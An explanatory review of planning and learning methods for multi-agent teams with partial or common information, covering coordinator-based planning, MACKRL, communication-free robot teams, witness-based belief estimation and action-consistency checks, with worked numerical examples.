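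In one of Heng's experiments, a language model had to work out the current value of a setting that three teams had changed, reverted and changed again. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three answers were possible, and the model solved between 12 and 17 tasks, about as many as it would by guessing. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes did not raise its score significantly above chance, but the model solved all 40 again when it was given a sentence stating the missing event.

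By contrast, the two robots that see a row and a column have enough information between them to locate the target, so if they fail to find it, better communication could fix the problem.

### The coordinator

In most teams, members share some information but not all of it. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) simplifies planning for such teams by separating what all the agents have in common from what each knows privately.

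One way to plan from common information is to imagine a coordinator that sees only that information. The right action may depend on something only one agent has seen, so the coordinator gives each agent a rule, called a prescription, that assigns an action to every possible private observation. For example, a prescription for the transport might be "climb if you saw the explosion, otherwise stay low".

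The simplest case has two agents, one public signal and one private signal for each agent. All the signals and actions have two possible values. Each agent can receive four combinations of signals and has 2⁴ = 16 policies, which gives 256 pairs of policies to compare. With a coordinator, the planner can treat each value of the public signal separately. Each agent then has only four possible rules for choosing an action from its private signal, so there are 16 pairs of rules for each value of the public signal and 32 in all.

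### Two rescuers and a lamp

Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers looking for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80 percent of the time. The team earns 10 if both choose the victim's door and loses 10 if both choose the other one.

If the rescuers lose 2 for splitting up, they should follow their own signals, which earns 5.36 on average. If they lose 20 for splitting up, following the signals loses 0.4 on average, so they would do better to ignore the signals and agree on a door in advance, which earns 0. Someone who saw both signals could earn 6 in either case.

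Both rescuers now also always see a lamp that points to the correct door with probability *r*. The following results are an original calculation, with a loss of 2 for splitting up. The coordinator sees the lamp but not the private signals. The doors started out equally likely, so the coordinator assigns probability *r* to the door the lamp points to.

| Coordinator's belief in the lamp's door | Both obey the lamp | Both follow their own signals | Better rule |
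|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10 | 5.36 | Obey the lamp |
| 0.90 | 8 | 5.36 | Obey the lamp |
| 0.80 | 6 | 5.36 | Obey the lamp |
| 0.70 | 4 | 5.36 | Follow own signal |
| 0.50 | 0 | 5.36 | Follow own signal |

None of the other 14 pairs of rules does better in any row. As the lamp becomes less reliable, the coordinator's belief approaches 50 percent, where it started. The best rule changes when the lamp's accuracy falls to about 77 percent. Between 77 and 80 percent, the lamp is less accurate than either private signal, but the rescuers should still follow it because doing so never splits them up. If the penalty for splitting up were 20, they should follow any lamp more accurate than chance.

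Suppose instead that the lamp always points to the correct door, but each rescuer independently has a 10 percent chance of not noticing it. A rescuer who sees the lamp knows where the victim is, but the lamp is no longer common information, so the coordinator doesn't see it. The coordinator's belief stays at 50 percent whichever way the lamp points.

The lamp's direction is now part of each rescuer's private information. Each has six possible combinations of lamp and signal, so there are 64 rules per rescuer and 4,096 pairs to compare. The best rule is for each rescuer to follow the lamp if they notice it and their own signal if they don't. This earns about 9.52, compared with the 10 they would earn if both always noticed the lamp. In this case, the missed observations lower the reward only slightly, but they make planning considerably harder.

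### Planning over many steps

For longer tasks, Nayyar and colleagues repeat the same process at each step:

1. The coordinator looks at everything the agents have in common so far.
2. It works out how likely each combination of world state and private information is.
3. It gives each agent a rule based on these probabilities.
4. Each agent applies its rule to its private information and acts.
5. New common information arrives, and the coordinator updates its probabilities.

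The planner finds the best rules by working backwards from the last step. The coordinator is effectively a single agent with imperfect sensors, so existing planning methods for such agents apply. The hidden part of the coordinator's world also includes what the agents privately know.

The team doesn't need a real coordinator. Each agent has the common information and knows the coordinator's strategy, so it can work out every agent's rule and apply its own. Nayyar and colleagues prove that any policy for the original team has a matching coordinator's strategy with the same expected reward, and vice versa, so planning this way loses no reward.

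The coordinator can also learn from actions, as the escort did from the transport's change of speed. Suppose the coordinator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the radar is gone, and the transport notices 44 percent of explosions. The coordinator tells the transport to climb only if the transport saw an explosion. If the transport then speeds up, the coordinator becomes certain that the radar is gone. If the transport stays slow, the coordinator's estimate falls to about 36 percent.

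Anything the coordinator is certain of is true in every situation that fits the common information, so the agents mutually believe it. If the agents have no observations in common, the coordinator learns nothing during the task and has to choose all the rules in advance. When all observations are common, each rule is just an instruction to act, and the team can plan like a single agent.

The agents must also never forget common information. If their shared memory lost part of it, the coordinator could no longer update its probabilities in this way.

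Hard problems remain hard with this method. An agent with 16 possible combinations of private observations and two actions has 65,536 possible rules, and three such agents have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations of rules. Garrido-Merchán points out that no shortcut can remove this difficulty in general, because the original problem is NEXP-hard. The coordinator may also have to plan for infinitely many possible beliefs. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the states, actions and observations are all finite, in a related model where players can have different rewards.

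### Learning to use common knowledge

Nayyar and colleagues' method requires a full model of the task. In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) instead trained agents by trial and error to coordinate using what they could see in common. In their method, MACKRL, agents first work out their common knowledge from who can see whom.

Suppose agents A and B stand 6 metres apart, and each sees everything within 9 metres. An enemy stands 2 metres beyond B, so it is 8 metres from A. Both agents see the enemy and each other, and each knows how far the other can see. A can therefore tell that B sees the enemy, B can tell that A does, each can tell that the other can tell this, and so on without limit. If the enemy were 6 metres beyond B, only B would see it.

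A third agent, C, can see farther than A and B and watches them from too far away for them to see it. C sees everything they see, but none of it is common knowledge among the three agents, because A and B don't know what C can see.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If all members of a group can see each other, their common knowledge of the objects around them consists of everything they all see. If even one member cannot see another, the group has no common knowledge of those objects. The proof assumes that agents see objects either perfectly or not at all, and that everyone knows the rule for who can see what.

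A pair of agents can therefore have common knowledge that the whole team lacks. MACKRL takes advantage of this by making decisions at three levels:

1. A pair selector divides the team into pairs, using only what the whole team has in common.
2. A pair controller uses what the two agents have in common. It either chooses actions for both or leaves them to decide separately.
3. If they decide separately, each agent chooses an action from everything it has seen itself.

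Each agent runs these steps on its own. Two paired agents give the pair controller the same information, so they get the same answer without exchanging messages. When the controller makes random choices during training, both agents use the same random numbers.

The number of possible pairings grows quickly with team size, reaching 10,395 for a team of 11. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tried restricting the team to a random selection of pairings, which slowed learning only modestly.

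### What MACKRL achieved

The first test was a game in which a coin toss chose one of two payoff tables. Sometimes the agents had common knowledge of which table was chosen. At other times, each agent had a separate chance of seeing it. Each agent saw the table 75 percent of the time overall, so the researchers could vary how much of this information was common without changing how often each agent had it.

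Agents that learned independently did no better as more of their information became common knowledge. Agents that used only common knowledge improved steadily, but ignored their private observations. MACKRL matched the independent learners when the agents had no common knowledge, and did better than both other groups when only some of their information was common. It did not beat a central controller with access to both agents' observations, but matched the controller when everything the agents saw was common knowledge.

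The researchers then made each agent sometimes mistake a private observation for common knowledge, or the reverse, so the agents could calculate different probabilities for what the pair should do. The researchers reduced the resulting disagreements by having the agents use a shared random number.

Suppose A calculates that it should attack with probability 60 percent, and B calculates 50 percent. If they chose randomly and separately, they would disagree half the time. Instead, they share one random number between 0 and 1. A attacks if it is below 0.6, and B attacks if it is below 0.5, so they disagree only the 10 percent of the time that the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6.

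MACKRL's performance declined gradually as the errors became more frequent. This is encouraging for robots with noisy sensors, but the test used a single game with fixed payoffs. The same errors would lower performance more in a task with a heavy penalty for disagreement.

MACKRL was also tested in StarCraft II, a video game in which the agents controlled small groups of soldiers with limited sight. On all three maps, it learned faster than the competing methods COMA and QMIX, and its final win rate was similar to QMIX's. It also beat Central-V, the method it was built on, in learning speed and final performance.

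Because the researchers kept the other settings the same, they attribute the advantage over Central-V to common knowledge. MACKRL also adds a new decision structure, which might account for part of the gain. However, the behavior of the pair controllers supports the researchers' explanation. They learned to leave most decisions to the individual agents when the pair had few enemies in common view, and to choose joint actions when it had more.

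### Newer planning methods

Recent work has focused on which problems the common-information approach can solve efficiently. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies teams that learn what to share as well as how to act. Some information is shared automatically at each step, and agents can share more for a penalty. Everything they share goes to the whole team, so it becomes common information.

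Liu and colleagues show that this problem is intractable in general when one agent's actions affect what a teammate observes, but the teammate doesn't know what those actions were based on. The helicopters fit this description because the escort observes the transport's speed but not what the transport saw.

Planning becomes easier if the teammate also has the information the action was based on. Liu and colleagues' algorithms take quasi-polynomial time on several examples of this kind that meet some further conditions. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

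Agents can also share conclusions instead of observations. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2026) have each agent suggest what the whole team should do. A teammate lists the beliefs the agent might hold and discards those that would have led to a different suggestion. In an illustration with three agents, one suggestion reduces 12 possible beliefs to two. The teammate then combines the remaining beliefs with its own to choose an action.

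In tests on standard problems, this method worked almost as well as central control when the suggestions ruled out enough beliefs. It assumes that agents can send messages without penalty and that every message arrives.

In practice, Asmar and Kochenderfer combine the agents' beliefs by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling them. This suits agents with independent evidence, but it can count a common observation twice. If two rescuers have seen only the same lamp, which is right 90 percent of the time, each is 90 percent sure of the door. Multiplying and rescaling their probabilities gives almost 99 percent, although they have no more evidence together than either had alone. Asmar and Kochenderfer also describe a slower method that avoids this by working out what each agent observed.

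Other planners don't rely on common information. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) points out that teams don't always have common information to exploit. Its method repeatedly improves one agent's policy at a time in response to the others'. It reaches a local optimum, which may be as poor as the one in the mail game where both players always wait.

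### Agents that have not planned together

The coordinator's method requires the agents to know the same strategy as well as see the same things. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents each send a 0 or a 1 and earn a point if they match. One pair may learn to always send 0 and another to always send 1. Both pairs get perfect scores, but an agent from one pair would never score with an agent from the other.

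Language models face a similar problem when they work with an unfamiliar partner. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the Dec-POMDP framework, a model could use a light that both players can see to signal whether an animal was a cat or a dog. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" would probably mean cat, the first option, but recognized that there was no inherent reason to prefer this reading. Using the light was risky because the players hadn't agreed on what it meant. The model weighed a possible reward of 10 for using it against a guaranteed 5 for removing a wall.

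## Robot teams that observe instead of communicating

Robots that set out together can agree on much more before they lose contact than the language models in that game, which had no chance to agree on what the light meant. *Epistemic Prediction and Planning with Implicit Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams* (Bramblett, Gao and Bezzo, 2023) describes robots that search an unfamiliar area for tasks and can communicate only at close range. Staying close would slow the search, so the robots split up, and each keeps track of the others by simulating them.

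### Simulated teammates

Each robot's simulation contains several copies of every teammate, called belief particles, which represent different ways the teammate might be progressing. In the experiments, each teammate had three copies. The first travelled at the normal speed of 2 metres per second, and the others at 1 and 0.5 metres per second in case a fault had slowed the teammate down. The simulation also contains copies of the robot itself, called empathy particles, which represent where its teammates might expect it to be.

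Before they separate, the robots agree on an order for the copies, from most to least likely. At first they all assume that each robot is following its first copy. A robot may leave its first copy's path to go around an obstacle or complete a task, but it then returns to that copy so its teammates can find it. The copies steer around only the obstacles the whole team knows about, so every robot can calculate the same paths. After a set time apart, the copies head towards each other, which gives the robots a place to meet.

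Bramblett and colleagues work through an example in which the third of three robots develops a fault:

1. Robot 3 starts following its second, slower copy. It knows that the others still expect it to follow the first.
2. The three first copies come within radio range of each other. Robots 1 and 2 meet, but Robot 3 is not where they expected.
3. Robot 3's simulation shows that the first copies have met, so it knows that the others have now missed it.
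4. All three robots switch to the second copies and head for the place where those will meet.

The missed meeting works as a public event because every robot can calculate when the first copies meet and can tell that the whole team has not made contact. If their clocks and simulations agree and the radio never fails at short range, the robots mutually believe that the meeting failed, even though Robot 3 has seen and heard nothing.

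The designers have to list the possible faults in advance. A robot that breaks down completely behaves like none of its copies, so the others may never find it.

In simulations, two robots searched 15 random areas, each 50 metres square, with up to two faults per search. They finished sooner than robots that always stayed within 10 metres of each other, and their median time was similar to that of robots with unlimited radio range. Bramblett and colleagues also tested the method on two real robots. One developed a fault, and when they next met, the other took on a larger share of the search.

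### Predicting, looking and revising

Nicola Bezzo's group later studied robot teams with no radio communication. In *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (Reasoner and Bezzo, 2026), the whole team has to gather at a task, but a robot that finds the task cannot tell the others where to go.

Each robot now tracks where its teammates are, where each teammate thinks the robot itself is, and where each teammate thinks the other robots are. Suppose Red and Blue are both exploring, and Blue comes into view. Red goes through one cycle as follows:

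1. **Predict.** Red moves its copy of Blue along the route Blue should take if it is still exploring. Explorers head for unexplored areas away from their teammates, so Red can work this route out.
2. **Look.** Red's laser scanner detects Blue, and Red measures the distance between the real Blue and the copy.
3. **Notice.** If the distance is above a threshold, Red treats the sighting as unexpected. Blue has left its route, so it probably knows something that Red doesn't, such as where the task is.
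4. **Revise.** Red has a probability for each combination of robots that might have found the task. With three robots there are eight combinations. Red gives more weight to those in which Blue has found it, then adopts the most likely combination.
5. **Act.** Red heads for an unexplored area on the side away from Blue, and updates its copies to match.

Blue can use Red's last step to guide Red. Blue approaches so that Red is between Blue and the task. When Red sees Blue and turns away, it heads towards the task. Reasoner and Bezzo call this fetching. If Blue came into view on the wrong side, it would drive Red away from the task, so Blue has to plan its path around Red's field of view.

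Blue's position therefore works as a message, much as the transport's change of speed did, but it is less reliable because Blue might be off its route only to avoid an obstacle. Red's probabilities are also only rough measures of the evidence, because Red changes them by fixed amounts instead of calculating how likely such a detour would be.

A robot that finds the task estimates when each teammate would get there without help and how long fetching each one would take. It then chooses the action that should get the last robot there soonest. A teammate that arrives later can reconstruct this choice. In one example, Blue finds the task and goes to fetch Red, because Red would take longer than Green to find it. When Green arrives, it checks its record of Blue's predicted route and sees that Blue would already have passed the task. Green infers that Blue would have gone to fetch Red, so it waits.

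Reasoner and Bezzo call this third-order reasoning because it involves Green's belief about Blue's belief about Red. That is only two levels of belief, far fewer than mutual belief requires, but it can be enough here because a wrong guess usually just wastes time. The robots may need more mutual belief to carry out the task together, though by then they are all within a metre of the task and can probably see each other.

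The researchers ran 600 simulated trials with teams of two, three and four robots, half of them in areas with obstacles. They compared the method with robots that predicted where their teammates were but did not reason about their beliefs. The new method was at least as fast in 93.3 percent of trials and slower in about 40 trials. When the robots fetched each other, they saved 169 seconds on average, or 20.8 percent. This average seems to cover only the trials in which they saved time, so it probably overstates the usual benefit of fetching.

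In one laboratory run, three real robots gathered in 115 seconds, versus 199 seconds with the simpler method. This is a 42 percent reduction, not the 57.8 percent that Reasoner and Bezzo report.

The robots in the comparison group could not fetch each other, so the experiments show that fetching helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from reasoning about beliefs. A comparison with robots that fetched their teammates using only predicted positions would help isolate the effect of that reasoning.

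### Watching the same outsider

Robots that rely on separate observations can come to hold different beliefs about their team. *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by having every agent watch the same outsider, called a witness. The witness reacts to the whole team, so its behaviour contains information about teammates that an agent can't see.

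In one task, a team of predators herds a prey animal towards a goal. The prey moves away from all the predators at once, and those nearby affect it most. If it swerves left for no visible reason, a predator is probably on its right.

Each agent can observe only one other actor at a time. It uses a neural network, identical across the team, to estimate the team's state from that actor's recent behaviour. It then feeds this estimate into a policy that the researchers trained on the true state.

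In the baseline method, each agent observes whichever actor it is least sure about and uses models of the others' behaviour to fill in the rest. The table shows success rates over 1,000 episodes per method for each task:

| Task | Witness | Watching the witness | Baseline | Seeing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | The prey | 92.0% | 13.3% | 100.0% |
| Drones guarding a caravan | The attacking drone | 74.7% | 9.8% | 99.1% |
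| Football passing drill | The opponent | 36.8% | 0.0% | 67.3% |
| Firefighting | The fire | 71.0% | 49.3% | 98.6% |
| Market | The supplier | 97.5% | 38.3% | 97.5% |

These differences are much too large to be due to chance. How well the method works seems to depend on how much the witness reveals. In the market task, the supplier decides how much material to release based on the producers' total stock and efficiency, which is most of what each producer needs to know. The football opponent chases the ball, so it reveals little about the players waiting for a pass, which Mehlman and colleagues suggest may explain the low score.

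A witness that reacts to a total doesn't reveal the individual amounts. If two producers hold 30 units between them, the supplier behaves the same way whether they have 15 each or 10 and 20. The results fit this pattern, since the network estimated the team's average position well but, like the baseline, estimated the differences between members poorly.

For many tasks, a summary of the whole group is enough. The researchers also tested a herd of 40 predators, described by the centre, direction and shape of an ellipse, and a market with 60 producers, described by the average stock and two percentiles. The teams succeeded almost as often as teams that could see everything. The researchers had no baseline at this size because it would have needed too many observations.

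The shared view may account for only part of the gap between the method and the baseline, because the two also differ in other ways. The baseline uses hand-built models instead of a trained network. It also assumes that teammates follow a central controller, when they actually follow a policy trained to imitate it, and small errors from this mismatch could build up.

The witnesses followed fixed policies in training and testing. If the prey changed its habits, the network's estimates could become wrong, and all the agents would probably make similar mistakes, as the guards did when a power surge set off both alarms. Mehlman and colleagues leave the problem of witnesses that try to mislead the team to future work.

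The agents' estimates agree more closely than the baseline's, but no agent represents what its teammates believe. Their actions are coordinated because identical networks produce similar outputs from similar observations. The method therefore produces agreement without mutual belief in the strict sense.

This could matter if one agent lost sight of the witness, for example if smoke hid the prey from one predator. The other predators would act as if that predator still shared their estimates, because their software has no record of what it has seen. Agents with Ioerger's belief database could mark that predator's belief as unknown, then send a message if they had a radio.

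### Learning how teammates see the world

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Think How Your Teammates Think*, instead train each agent to model its teammates' perceptions and decisions. Their method, AIM, does three things for each teammate:

- It redraws the scene from the teammate's position, using only what the agent estimates that both of them can see.
- It produces a "belief portrait", a set of numbers that summarises what is likely to guide the teammate's decision.
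- It uses both results to predict the teammate's action. During training, it compares the prediction with what the teammate actually did and corrects itself.

AIM then selects the teammates whose perceptions it seems to model most accurately and gives the most weight to those that matter most for its own decision. The agents exchange no messages during the task.

In StarCraft II, Wu and colleagues compared AIM with QMIX, which does not model teammates in this way. They also tried a version of AIM that built the belief portrait from the teammate's estimated viewpoint instead of the agent's own:

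| Map | AIM, agent's own viewpoint | AIM, teammate's viewpoint | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 94.0 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| 3M_vs_2z5m | 93.3 | 84.4 | 32.3 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 58.7 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 67.6 | 53.6 | 0.0 |

Taking the teammate's viewpoint made the results worse on every map. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the agent's estimate of what the teammate can see, which carry over into the belief portrait.

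The portrait contains whatever helps to predict the teammate's action, which need not include anything the teammate takes to be true, so it is also not a belief in the sense of the levels described earlier. AIM does not guarantee that two agents will choose compatible actions, even if its average score is high.

### Choosing the same plan with different information

Robots that could collide may need such a guarantee. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Shimron and colleagues, 2024) considers two robots that have made different observations since they last talked. Each works out the best joint action, which specifies what both robots should do, then carries out its own part. If they choose different joint actions, they may carry out a combination that neither chose.

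Before acting, each robot makes a three-step check:

1. It works out the best joint action from its own observations.
2. For every observation its teammate might have made, it works out what the teammate would choose.
3. For every observation that the teammate might think the robot itself has made, it works out what it would have chosen.

If the answer is the same in every case, the robot acts without sending a message. Otherwise, the robots share some observations and repeat the check. Kundu and colleagues prove that this process always ends with both robots choosing the same joint action, and that the action is the best choice given what each of them knows.

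Suppose two robots must choose the same room to search for a victim, and they last agreed that the victim was 90 percent likely to be in the left room rather than the right. Each has since taken one private reading that is correct 75 percent of the time. A reading of "right" would lower a robot's confidence in the left room to 75 percent, so it would still choose left. The check passes, and neither robot sends a message. If they had last agreed on 60 percent, a reading of "right" would lower this to 33 percent and change the robot's choice. The check would fail, and both robots would send their readings.

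The check is much stronger than the shortcut that let one helicopter enter the valley alone, because it covers every observation that the robots' shared history allows. When it passes, both robots choose left in every situation reachable in any number of steps. If the method and the observation model are common knowledge, the robots mutually believe that they will both search the left room, though they can still disagree about how likely the victim is to be there. The check covers the same cases for both robots, so it can't pass for one and fail for the other.

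The number of possible histories grows quickly with each step since the robots last talked. With four possible readings per step, each robot has more than a million to consider after ten steps. The check also fails if even one unlikely history would lead to a different choice.

Kundu and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed version that lets a robot act when enough of the probability favours one joint action. In one example, a robot goes ahead with an 80 percent chance that its teammate has chosen the same action. The robots send fewer messages, but they lose mutual belief about what they will do and accept a known risk of choosing different actions.

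Even the strict version does not replace communication completely. Each robot must know what the other has done so far, so Kundu and colleagues assume that the robots send each other their actions, which requires much less data than sending camera images. The strict version also works for only two robots.

### Agreeing on the best plan

Two robots can also agree on a plan they would reject if they pooled their information. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) illustrates this with robots looking for fires.

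In a simplified version with invented numbers, the robots want to examine whichever of two cells they are less sure about. They are 80 percent sure what is in cell A. They started with no idea about cell B, but each has taken a private reading of it that is correct 75 percent of the time. Whatever its reading was, each robot is now 75 percent sure about cell B, so both choose to examine it, and the three-step check passes. But if both readings were "empty", combining them would make the robots 90 percent sure about cell B, and cell A would be the better choice.

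In Shimron and Indelman's method, each robot considers what its teammate might have seen and chooses the action most likely to be best given everyone's data. In this example, the two readings agree 62.5 percent of the time, so both robots would choose cell A. If the designer required more certainty, the robots would communicate first.

The researchers tested the method in 75 simulated runs on a 4-by-4 grid. The final score measures how much uncertainty would remain if the robots pooled their data, and scores closer to zero are better.

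| Method | Conflicting choices | Communication | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 50% | 0% | −7.57 |
| Relaxed check from Kundu and colleagues | 25% | 12.5% | −7.55 |
| Shimron and Indelman | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 |
| Everything shared | 0% | 100% | −7.44 |

Both methods halved conflicts while using an eighth of the communication full sharing would need. The new method's score was almost as good as full sharing's, but the differences in score are small compared with the reported spread of 0.4 to 0.5. A quarter of the choices still conflicted, partly because the researchers' very loose threshold let a robot act on a probability of little more than 20 percent. Robots that could collide would need a stricter threshold and would have to send more messages to meet it.
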